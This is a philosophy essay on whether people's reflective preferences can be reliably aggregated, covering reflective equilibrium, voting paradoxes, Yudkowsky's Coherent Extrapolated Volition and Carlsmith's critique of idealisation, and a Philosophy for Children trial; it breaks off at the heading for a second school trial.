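# Whether people's reflective preferences can be aggregated reliably when few have the time or training to reflect

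## What reflective preferences are and what reliable aggregation would require

A person's reflective preferences are the preferences she would hold after thinking carefully about her values. They may differ from what she prefers now. Aggregation combines the preferences or judgments of many people into one result for the group, using a rule such as majority vote or averaging. Several proposals in ethics and political theory would have a group act on the aggregate of its members' reflective preferences, even when the members want something else today. The obstacle seems practical at first, because careful thought about values takes time and some skill, and most people have little of either to spare. Those who do reflect often still disagree.

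On 11 September 2026 Britain's elected House of Commons rejected a bill that would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live seek an assisted death, subject to the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. The government stayed neutral, so members voted on conscience. The count was 286 to 270, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026), and the same chamber had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before. That earlier bill stalled in the unelected House of Lords under more than 1,200 amendments, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*.

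Some of the disagreement was about facts. Zubir Ahmed, a member and cancer surgeon, told the House that his own six-month prognoses are wrong as often as they are right. But a member who knew exactly how accurate such prognoses are would still have had to weigh a dying person's choice against the danger that vulnerable people would be pressured to die.

The margin moved by 39 between the two votes. About twenty members changing sides would account for that, and so might differences in who voted. Attack of the Fanboy's *MPs Voted Down the Assisted Dying Bill* reports that one member who did change sides, Janet Daby, said she had nightmares after supporting the earlier version and could not in good conscience vote for it again. The nightmares may have reminded her of a consideration she had underrated, or they may only have distressed her. An outsider can hardly tell which, and her vote is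 counted the same way in both cases.

### Present and reflective preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, distinguished manifest from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones she shows in her behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that hinder rational choice. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to define the good of society by true preferences only. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they would survive full information and careful thought. Anyone who aggregates reflective preferences has to decide whether to add a similar moral rule, because careful thought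 may not remove such preferences.

Identifying a person's "true preferences" can mean correcting their beliefs about how to get what they want, or correcting what they want for its own sake. In an example from Regan's *On Preferences and Promises* (1985), a reply to Harsanyi, Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, not knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Telling Jones the facts changes his travel plans but not his aim. The second kind of correction would apply to an adult who longs for artistic achievement because, as a child, she was mistaken about what would please her parents. Her longing is now an ultimate preference, meaning that she wants artistic achievement for its own sake, so removing it changes what she cares about. Philosophers use the term "idealisation" for replacing a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under better conditions. Regan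 doubts that satisfying a merely hypothetical ultimate preference benefits someone who does not have it.

Questions such as assisted dying involve both kinds of correction. A member who votes differently after learning how unreliable prognoses are has corrected a factual belief, as Jones did. One who comes to think she has given too little weight to the choices of the dying has revised a more basic value.

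### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Harsanyi's definition does not specify what careful thought about one's values involves. The usual answer in moral philosophy is the method of reflective equilibrium, which Knight describes as the field's dominant method in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999) named the method and gave the best-known account of it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971.

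Reflective preferences are built from considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person makes calmly, with the relevant information and without an obvious source of distortion. Rawls discards judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The person needs the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. Rawls's earlier *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) set a stricter test with seven conditions. Among other things, the judge must be safe from the consequences of her verdict, must have inquired into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair hearing, and must feel certain. But she needs only normal intelligence and no special training in logic or mathematics. By that standard, most people could produce considered judgments if they had the facts and could consider them calmly.

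The next steps take more work. The person looks for general principles that would account for her considered judgments. She works out what each principle implies for further cases and compares that with her own judgments about them. Where they conflict, she amends the principle or withdraws the judgment, then checks again. Rawls treats some judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle has to fit, though even these can be revised. (In his own theory, he also adjusts the description of an imagined choice in which people pick principles without knowing their place in society.) The person is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree and she knows how the judgments follow from the principles, though a new case or argument may upset it.

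The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the entry Knight's replaced, gives an example of adjusting principles and judgments. Many people begin with the principle that age, like race, is morally irrelevant to who gets medical treatment, so they judge rationing by age to be as bad as rationing by race. Then they consider how the two policies would work over whole lives. Everyone ages, but nobody passes through all the races, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently can treat everyone alike over a lifetime, while a racial rule cannot. Someone who finds this convincing narrows the principle and withdraws the judgment that rationing by age is always wrong. She still judges rationing by race to be wrong and can better explain why.

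Rawls distinguishes two versions of reflective equilibrium, which later writers call narrow and wide. In the narrow version, a person smooths out irregularities in the views she already has. In the wide version, she considers every conception she might plausibly adopt and all the philosophical arguments for each. Rawls thinks only the wide version matters to moral philosophy, but he doubts that anyone can reach it. In his view, the most a person can do is study the conceptions she knows from the philosophical tradition and any others that occur to her. Even that would be hard for someone with a job and a family. A shortage of time and training is therefore a mild obstacle to collecting considered judgments but a severe one to getting close to wide equilibrium.

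The process also may not have a single end point for each person. Rawls asks whether an ideal equilibrium exists, whether it is unique and whether anyone can reach it, and he allows that where a person stops may depend on her starting judgments or the course of her reflection. *Reflective Equilibrium*, a handbook chapter by Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), describes an imaginary inquirer named Oona. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that society should tax people to give everyone a good life, and that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. A utilitarian principle would fit the last two beliefs if she gave up the first. But Oona trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysics, so she keeps a version of the first and ends up near Rawls's theory of justice. Someone with the same beliefs but more confidence in the metaphysics could stop at the utilitarian principle,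 and it is hard to say what mistake she would have made.

All this concerns one person at a time. Rawls wrote that for his purposes only the views of the reader and the author counted. Knight describes several attempts to make the method public. In one, people with different moral outlooks reach their own equilibria and converge on shared political principles, each for their own reasons. In another, researchers survey or interview the public and revise their theory in response. A more cautious variant uses only the public's judgments about particular cases and leaves the theorising to the philosopher, on the ground that many people have no settled moral principles or have principles that conflict. This requires much less of the public, but it aggregates considered judgments at best, and the philosopher does the reflecting.

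### Three senses of reliability

Repeatability means that the same procedure, run again on the same people or on a similar group, gives the same result. The two Commons votes appear to fail this test, but if members learned something about prognosis or safeguards between the votes, a changed result is desirable. Rawls's 1951 conditions include a similar requirement. If a third of competent judges decide a type of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest cannot say, none of their verdicts counts as a considered judgment, because it would be unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people differ. Repeatability is easy to achieve without reflection, since a parliament that rejected every bill unread would produce the same result every time.

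Independence from irrelevant influences means that the result does not change with factors that ought to make no difference. An order effect, for example, is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which cases come up, and a framing effect is one caused only by how the same facts are worded. Researchers can test for both without knowing the right answer to the moral question, by varying the order or wording and comparing the results. But they need moral judgment to decide which factors are irrelevant. Kauppinen and Hirvelä make this point about evolution, which plausibly disposed people to think the survival of their relatives good. That origin discredits the belief only if one assumes that such survival has no value, which very few people do. Wording and physical distance are easier to dismiss than evolutionary origin, and Daby's nightmares fall somewhere in between.

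Fidelity means that the result matches either what people would conclude by standards they accept or the right answer, if there is one. Whether these two targets can differ depends on the nature of morality. Moral realists hold that moral questions have right answers regardless of what anyone thinks. On that view, a whole population could reflect impeccably, agree, and still be mistaken. Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain that coherence does not prevent this, because false beliefs can support and explain one another just as well as true ones can. They conclude that reflection needs starting points with some credibility of their own. A realist who wants to aggregate reflective preferences therefore needs some reason to think that reflection tends to bring people closer to the truth.

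Some constructivists hold that moral truths depend on the attitudes people would have once those attitudes were coherent. On this view, a person's reflective conclusion cannot miss the truth in the way a realist fears. But if two people's attitudes settle in different places, each may have the right answer relative to her own attitudes, and no further fact determines which answer the group should adopt. Fidelity for the group can then only mean that the rule represents the differing conclusions fairly, and people may disagree about fairness too. Knight reports that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoids choosing sides by holding that two conflicting equilibria can be equally justified, which he regards as a form of pluralism and not a problem for the method.

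Someone undecided between realism and constructivism can still use the weaker standard and ask what people would conclude by their own lights. This assumes only that there is a reasonably definite fact about what they would conclude, and Oona's case suggests that sometimes there may not be.

### A vote among 100 people

Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people favour option X and 40 favour Y, and that careful reflection would move half of X's supporters to Y and nobody the other way. The result then depends on who reflects and who votes.

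| Who reflects | Who votes | Votes for X | Votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All 100 | All 100 | 30 | 70 |
| A representative 20 | All 100 | 54 | 46 |
| A representative 20 | Only those 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 who favoured Y already | Only those 20 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a representative sample of 20 people contains 12 supporters of X and 8 of Y. If reflection moves six of the X supporters to Y, then Y has a 14 to 6 majority in the sample, but six changed votes are too few to change the result of a vote by the whole group.

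When everybody votes but only 20 people have reflected, the problem is a shortage of time. Y would win if 11 people changed sides (ten would produce a tie). Three in ten of those who reflect change sides, so about 37 people would have to reflect for the vote to have the same winner as if everyone had. Finding time for a handful more people to reflect would improve some votes but would not change the winner.

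Restricting the vote to the 20 gives the reflective answer without requiring everyone to reflect, if the 20 are representative. A random draw may not produce a split of exactly 12 and 8. If the group draws 20 names at random, a vote among those 20 gives Y a majority in about 97 draws out of 100. But if all 100 vote after the same 20 have reflected, X gets a majority in about 97 draws out of 100. The two procedures are equally repeatable and nearly always produce opposite winners, so repeatability is no reason to prefer either. The vote of the 20 is better on fidelity to the group's reflective preferences, assuming reflection changes people's preferences as it does in the example.

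Lack of training can make aggregation unreliable even when everyone has enough time. Suppose all 100 people get a free month to reflect, and the 30 who would move to Y by their own standards must first notice a conflict between a principle they hold and a case they care about. If only nine of them are practised enough to notice it, X wins 51 to 49 even though everyone has reflected. If the 30 instead move only when they hear the case for Y last, the group chooses Y by 70 to 30 after one order of speakers and X by 60 to 40 after the other. More time spent reflecting in the same way would not help in either case. Teaching might, if it improves people's reasoning and doesn't just pass on the teacher's opinions.

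In the last row of the table, the problem is who reflects. The 20 people with time to spare all favoured Y beforehand, and they vote for Y unanimously. They would vote the same way whether reflection would move half of X's supporters to Y or none of them, and if it would move none, the whole group's reflective preference would be X by 60 to 40. Adding more Y supporters would not help, because even if all 40 reflected for a year, their votes would not show how any supporter of X would respond. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but people with time to think about ethics may well differ from others in income, schooling or temperament, and those differences may affect the conclusions they reach.

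### A majority cycle among three people

Even when a representative group has the time and training to reflect, aggregating its members' preferences may not produce a result. Suppose three people, each in a settled reflective equilibrium, are choosing among a ban on assisted dying, a narrow law allowing it for the terminally ill, and a wide law allowing it for anyone who suffers unbearably. Ana objects to all assisted dying and wants any exception to be small, so she ranks the ban first, the narrow law second and the wide law last. Ben ranks the narrow law first, the wide law second and the ban last. Cleo ranks the wide law first, the ban second and the narrow law last, because she thinks letting only some sufferers choose is worse than refusing everyone.

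Ana and Cleo prefer the ban to the narrow law. Ana and Ben prefer the narrow law to the wide one. Ben and Cleo prefer the wide law to the ban. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority rule produces no winner. This is called a majority cycle, and it occurs here even though none of the three has reasoned badly and each person's ranking is coherent.

If they vote on two options at a time and keep the winner for the next round, the order of the votes determines the result, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if they first vote between the ban and the narrow law, the wide law wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three, so the result fails the test of independence from irrelevant influences however carefully the voters have thought. Replacing majority rule does not remove every difficulty of this kind, since the economist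 Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of modest conditions.

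## Yudkowsky's proposal to infer what people would want if they reflected

When people lack the time to reflect, one option is to predict what they would conclude if they did, and to count the predictions as their votes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed doing this for all of humankind. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was asking what aim programmers should give an AI far more capable than themselves. Because he did not trust himself or anyone else to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt, he proposed that the AI work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree. The AI is hypothetical, the essay does not explain how to build it, and he warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

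If the AI could predict people's reflective preferences well, their lack of time and training would not matter, because nobody would have to reflect. A parent with two jobs would count as much as a professor of ethics. Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser or kinder people more weight. He argued that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and it may as well do the same for everyone.

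### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. As with Jones and his trip to Chicago, the correction doesn't change Fred's aim. But the AI would also need to know Fred's volition on questions he has never considered. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer and the question were how to program a benevolent AI, he would need years of teaching before he could answer. His answer might depend on how those years went, and the present Fred might not recognise the person he had become.

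The improved Fred meets four conditions. He knows more, as in the example of the boxes. He thinks faster, which also covers thinking longer and more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week, and prefer it. He is also more the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would deepen as he matured. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so it is not part of his volition. Finally, Fred has "grown up farther together" with everyone else. People form their views in company, so what Fred would think after years alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what he would think after years among other people.

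The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

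### One voter with no time to reflect

Yudkowsky had in mind the basic rules of a future society, but the steps are easier to follow with a single bill. Suppose Nadia drives a night bus, looks after two children and a frail mother, and has never had a free afternoon to think about assisted dying. If asked today, she would support the narrow law, covering only the terminally ill. The AI starts from a detailed model of her mind. In Yudkowsky's description, it then approximates what her opinions would be if she were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and grew up for another fifty years.

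Nadia assumes that doctors can tell who has six months left. If she learned how often they are wrong, she would immediately accept the correction and support the law less firmly. A year's thought would then show her a gap in her reasoning. She supports the law because she thinks people should choose for themselves, but that principle does not explain why only people who are about to die may choose. She could drop the six-month limit or find another reason for it. The AI predicts that she would drop it in 60 per cent of cases, so her view has a lot of spread.

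Some of her support also comes from resentment at having to care for her mother, and she would be ashamed to notice it. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she would worry more about parents who ask to die so as not to be a burden. She would deny this today, so the distance is medium. Finally, the AI predicts how her view would develop over years of talking with others, including disabled neighbours who fear pressure and a nurse who has watched people die badly.

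Perhaps Nadia opposes the narrow law in 55 per cent of the predicted cases and supports it in 45. In nearly all of them, she rejects any law that would let relatives make the request. The prediction replaces her firm support for the narrow law with weak opposition and adds a strong objection to something nobody had asked her about, though she has spent no time reflecting on either.

### Acting where wishes cohere

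The AI next compares Nadia's extrapolated wishes with everyone else's. Coherence increases as more people share a wish and as they hold it more strongly or with a more settled philosophy, and decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent.

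Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing strength of conviction against numbers. If each member of the 10 per cent counts seven times as much as each member of the 60 per cent, the minority wins by 70 to 60, but if each counts five times as much, it loses by 50 to 60. Somebody therefore has to decide how Nadia's strength of conviction compares with a stranger's. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings, so a rule that counts strength can avoid its conclusion, but only if comparing strength between people makes sense.

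The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying existing cheesecake. Under his proposal, the AI should leave options open where the predictions diverge, and shut down safely rather than guess if they are too chaotic.

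Leaving options open can favor some people over others. Ana, Ben and Cleo have no coherent wish about assisted dying as a group, because their preferences form a majority cycle. If the AI therefore does nothing and the law already bans assisted dying, Ana gets her first choice.

Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky reclassified these rules as ones people might adopt later, because he had come to think that requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He thought a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite that design entirely. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes of a majority vote of extrapolated volitions. The proposal therefore has no settled aggregation rule for its first decision, which may shape all the later ones.

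Coherence also doesn't guarantee a decent result. Harsanyi used a moral rule to exclude malicious preferences, but Yudkowsky refuses to add one, although he accepts that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might prevent a catastrophe but could hardly tell whether the AI had understood Nadia.

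### What could show that the preference is hers

The most direct evidence would be Nadia's agreement after someone explained the result to her. Yudkowsky thinks that among humans, a friend's answer after hearing the argument is decisive, even if the friend still disagrees. He relaxes this rule for the AI because a person might insist on a wish that would kill people.

However, a skilful explanation can produce agreement as well as reveal it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Researchers could check for this by having the AI argue for the opposite conclusion with people who resemble Nadia. If they agree just as often, her agreement is poor evidence. But Carlsmith does not think this check is enough. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly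 turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can't settle whether reading it belongs to proper reflection by noting that she would approve afterwards.

Researchers could also test predictions against real reflection. They could predict what 200 people would think about assisted dying after a month of paid study, seal the predictions, and compare them with what the people think after that month. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the method works for a month of study, but much weaker evidence that it works for fifty years of growth, or for a Nadia without her resentment, whom nobody can interview. The more reflection would change a person, the weaker the connection between the resulting preferences and the actual person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to succeed in hunting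 and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large simulated grid will eventually go blank. Even if schooling could turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it isn't obvious that the hunter-gatherer wants the computer scientist's curiosity.

Yudkowsky points out that the AI may not need to be right about each individual. It might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with something, while remaining unsure whether Nadia would. Errors about individuals can cancel out, but not if they fall too heavily on one side. Suppose 60 people in 100 would favour X after reflection and 40 would favour Y. If the AI gets one in ten wrong on each side, it reports 58 for X on average, and X still wins. If it gets one in ten of Y's supporters wrong but three in ten of X's, it reports only 46 for X, and Y wins despite having less support.

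To discover such a lopsided error, researchers would in practice need to compare the predicted preferences with those of people who had actually reflected. Prediction could mean that only a sample of people must reflect, but they would still need time and perhaps training.

### When idealisations disagree

The AI's designers must first choose how to idealise people, and accurate prediction would not help them choose. Nadia ends up leaning against the narrow law if they remove her resentment as a distortion, but in favour of it if they keep the resentment because it contains knowledge of how hard it is to care for a parent. Both are reasonable ways to idealise her. If many voters are like her, the group's result depends on which one the designers use.

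Yudkowsky would let people's extrapolated wishes choose between designs where possible. He would also let the AI try a few variants, changing how far it extrapolates and the order of the steps, until it found one that gave a coherent answer. He wants this search kept small, presumably because someone who tries enough definitions of "want" can find agreement almost anywhere. If several designs still endorse themselves but lead to different outcomes, he would accept any of them as long as life under that outcome is good. This gives up on finding the one answer that is faithful to Nadia, though it may be a sensible attitude to rescuing humanity from disaster. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the aim as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and following what has the most coherent support. This at least allows for people like Oona, whose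 reflection could end in more than one place.

Carlsmith examines the philosophical view behind such proposals, which he calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have a certain attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. Her idealised attitude is what makes the thing valuable, whereas a realist could agree that an ideal person would value the right things but would say that she was recognising value that was already there. Yudkowsky need not hold this view, and he denies that the AI's output would have moral authority. But he too needs a way to pick out the right idealisation, so Carlsmith's objections also apply to his proposal.

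The first objection is that what a person would want on reflection may be indeterminate. Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling neutral standard, and it works well for Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot. It works less well for Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she did not, because no further fact about the world settles which desire should take priority. The order in which people learn things may also matter. Two versions of Nadia who read all the same books in different orders might still disagree.

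Full information would also require an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light. The patterns compute something a little like happiness but probably not conscious. Galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal, but says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe has no way to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance between the two Joes is long, so the AI should be slow to act on what galaxy Joe recommends.

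Letting Nadia choose the method herself leads to circularity. Her present preferences about methods may conflict, and if they decide everything else, nothing can correct them. Using the method she would choose if she were idealised seems better, but someone must first idealise her by some other method. Her approving of the method afterwards is not enough either, because, as Carlsmith notes, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could well regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

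Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He thinks we cannot ask what Nadia would mean by wisdom if she were wiser without saying what "wiser" means. But we can ask what she would mean by it if she knew more and thought faster, and then ask the wiser person who results the same question. This breaks the circle because the series starts from the present Nadia. It leaves open whether she would reach the same idea of wisdom from a different first step, and when the process should stop. Carlsmith considers having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, and finds no reason not to use a hundred copies or a billion years.

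Carlsmith's last objection, passivity, is that idealising subjectivists treat a person's values as something for her to discover, when some of them may be hers to decide. Suppose someone with full information believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. When she asks what that is, the only answer is that she would try to do what she should, so at some point she has to choose. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable idealisation led to it.

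If Carlsmith is right, the AI's prediction is at most advice until Nadia accepts it. Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing when he says that people will probably have to find moral answers by making decisions. But an AI cannot save Nadia the time it takes to decide by predicting her decision, because she still has to make it herself.

Carlsmith does not conclude that idealisation is useless. His possible selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the remotely plausible ones wants to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Nadia's objection to letting relatives make the request might be similarly robust, since she still holds it in nearly every prediction. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

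### Small steps, each endorsing the next

A commenter on the essay agrees with Carlsmith that idealisation does not work as a definition of goodness, but defends it as a rule of thumb. People busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good, but they may be able to describe a version of themselves they would trust more, such as themselves without the danger. That version could then choose the next improvement better than they can.

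Nadia might begin with a week's sleep and someone to look after her mother. Once rested, she might ask how accurate prognoses are and talk to a hospice nurse, and would then choose her next step. Choosing each step this way deals with the paperclip case, because she would never endorse the first step towards it if she understood where it led. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version of idealisation to defer to.

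The commenter admits that the rule quickly loses its value. After a few steps, people have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems and face hard questions about which idealisation is best, and eventually about the moral issues themselves. Even the early steps involve value judgments, and the commenter thinks this is easier to see in groups, where a first step can change the balance of power. If everyone began with a month of public debate, for example, fluent speakers might gain more say over the second step. Nadia could also drift, approving each of twenty steps as she came to it even though she would have rejected the final result at the outset. Taking the steps herself would require time she lacks, and if an AI predicts her approval instead, its predictions still need evidence.

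### Why correct people's wishes at all

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If a person's own desires determine what is good for her, why use any desires except the ones she has? *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) recounts Enoch's argument. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to charge it. Enoch argues that, in the same way, it makes sense to inform people's desires if they are a guide to a good that doesn't depend on them, but a subjectivist denies that there is one.

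The subjectivist may answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch considers this ad hoc, since a theory needs something in its favour besides fitting the answers we already expect. He allows that his objection fails against subjectivists who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value.

Sobel replies that idealisation has an independent fact to track, namely what the option would really be like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester has the person clear their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry for each, and varies the order. The tester can take these precautions without knowing the person's favourite in advance, and they let the person respond to the flavours themselves rather than to leftover toothpaste. A desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not for that object. If Nadia supports the narrow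 law because she imagines that prognoses are reliable, the law she wants isn't quite the one proposed.

This is a good reason for the first of Yudkowsky's conditions, and perhaps for some of the second, since thinking longer can help a person understand her options better. It does little to justify removing Nadia's resentment or adding fifty years of growth, because these change the person responding to the law and not only her understanding of it. Sobel's defence also concerns a person's own good, and he grants that matters of taste lend only limited support to subjectivism about other values.

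It may even be impossible to give people an accurate picture of what each option would be like. Sobel has argued that someone who has already had many kisses cannot learn what it would have been like to have their first kiss with a particular person. Voters face a similar difficulty with assisted dying, which none of them has experienced. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is a further reply to Sobel.

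### Reliability and the assumption of convergence

It would be easy to make a program give the same result every time it runs with the same data and settings. It is harder to know whether two competent teams, each with a reasonable design, would get the same result from the same population. Nadia's case suggests that they might not.

The proposal is more promising as a way to keep irrelevant influences out of the result. A real voter can hear an argument for the first time only once, so nobody can observe how she would have responded if she had heard it later. An AI with a good model of her could predict her conclusions under both orders and many different wordings, then count only those that stayed the same. But how the programmers chose to idealise people's preferences would still influence the result, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that influence was legitimate.

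The extrapolation is plausibly accurate at short distance, where the AI mostly corrects factual errors and researchers can compare its predictions with what people conclude after learning the facts. At greater distances, its accuracy depends on whether there is a definite answer to what Nadia would conclude. Even if there is, a moral realist could worry that people would all make the same mistake. Yudkowsky says that if some chain of moral reasoning would convince every open-minded person, the extrapolation would find it. That covers moral truths that people can recognise, and he doubts that there is a single unifying theory to find.

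The AI will have much to act on only if different predictions for the same person give similar results, reasonable designs give roughly the same answers, and different people's wishes overlap. Yudkowsky argues mainly for the last condition. He says that many disagreements rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, and that hatreds cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, add up. The point about facts is sound as far as it goes, and better evidence about prognoses would probably narrow the dispute over assisted dying. But goodwill doesn't settle what to do, because Ana, Ben and Cleo might all care deeply about the dying and still have preferences that form a majority cycle.

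Yudkowsky accepts that people's wishes might not cohere, in which case humanity would not want anything in the sense his proposal requires. The AI should then stop rather than force an answer, and people would have to do the reflecting themselves, with no more time or training than before.

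## Trials of philosophy teaching in schools and universities

If people have to reflect for themselves, schools and universities might teach them how. In the example of the 100 voters, 21 people didn't notice a conflict in their own views because they lacked practice. If a course gave them that practice, the vote would match the group's reflective preferences.

Teaching philosophy could help people form reflective preferences by improving their reasoning, so that they notice more conflicts and bad inferences. It could also change their minds about a particular question without making them better at reasoning. A reflective preference must be a view that people would keep after hearing the best objections and living with it for a while, and neither effect guarantees this. Most researchers have measured reasoning or changes of mind, which are easier to measure.

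### A Philosophy for Children session

Philosophy for Children tries to teach reflection to whole classes of ordinary pupils. Matthew Lipman developed it in New Jersey in 1970, and schools in 60 countries have adopted some version of it, according to *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015). In Britain, the non-profit society SAPERE trains the teachers.

In SAPERE's version, the class sits in a circle with the teacher and agrees on rules of conduct. The teacher reads a story or shows a short film that raises a big idea such as fairness or truth. The pupils think in silence for a minute, then compare thoughts in pairs. Small groups each write a question that calls for a reasoned judgment, and the class votes on which one to discuss. Pupils must give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. The teacher asks for examples, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and encourages pupils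 to give up an opinion when they meet a good argument against it. At the end, each pupil states a final view, which may have changed, and nobody contradicts it. The class then reviews how the discussion went.

One class asked whether a healthy heart should go to someone who has not looked after himself. A pupil who says no might have to say whether she would also refuse a plaster cast to a boy who fell off a wall he had been told not to climb. If she would treat the boy, she has to amend her principle or explain why the two cases differ. Doing so is a small exercise in reflective equilibrium.

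Gorard and colleagues also reported problems in the sessions. Some pupils complained that others voted for their friends' questions, and some raised their hands but never got to speak. The programme has no set syllabus, and observers noticed that the teacher's own beliefs influenced some sessions. Over a whole country, these influences would partly cancel out if they differed from teacher to teacher, but not if most teachers leaned the same way.

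### The trial in 48 schools

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, funded a randomised trial of the programme in 2013. Gorard and colleagues assigned 22 primary schools to start at once and 26 to wait. All 48 had volunteered, and they had more poor pupils than average. Most of the 22 gave one philosophy lesson a week.

At the start, 3,159 pupils aged about eight to ten took a test of reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, and 2,821 of them took it again a year later. The pupils in the programme improved slightly more than the others, by 0.07 of a standard deviation. The reading and maths results cover only the 1,529 older pupils and compare their national assessments at ages seven and eleven. The programme pupils gained 0.12 of a standard deviation more in reading and 0.10 more in maths, or about two months' extra progress in each by the report's conversion. They gained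 almost nothing extra in writing.

The evaluators did not publish a test of statistical significance, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report* describes the dispute that followed. Camilla Nevill, the foundation's evaluation manager, replied that evaluators use various statistical approaches and that the result had a security rating of only three padlocks out of five. Andrew Old, a maths teacher, thought it entirely possible that the results were due to chance. He also objected that the foundation had announced them as evidence that philosophy helps with maths and English, rather than as a provisional finding.

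A rough calculation supports the critics. The evaluators randomised schools, and pupils at the same school tend to progress alike, so the 1,529 pupils provide much less information than if each had been assigned separately. When planning the trial, the evaluators supposed for illustration that a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between schools. If the same were true of pupils' progress, chance alone would produce a reading difference at least this large, in either direction, in nearly two out of five trials. If the share were only a tenth, the figure would be about one in four.

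The programme pupils began 0.16 of a standard deviation behind the comparison group in reading and finished 0.04 behind. When two groups differ by chance on one test, they tend to differ less on the next, so part of that gap might have closed without any philosophy. SAPERE's trainers rated how regularly and how well each school ran the sessions, and pupils at schools with higher ratings made no more progress than the others. Gorard and colleagues suggest that the ratings were inaccurate or that holding the sessions at all matters more than how teachers hold them. Ratings would also be unrelated to progress if the sessions had no effect on attainment.

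### The trial in 198 schools

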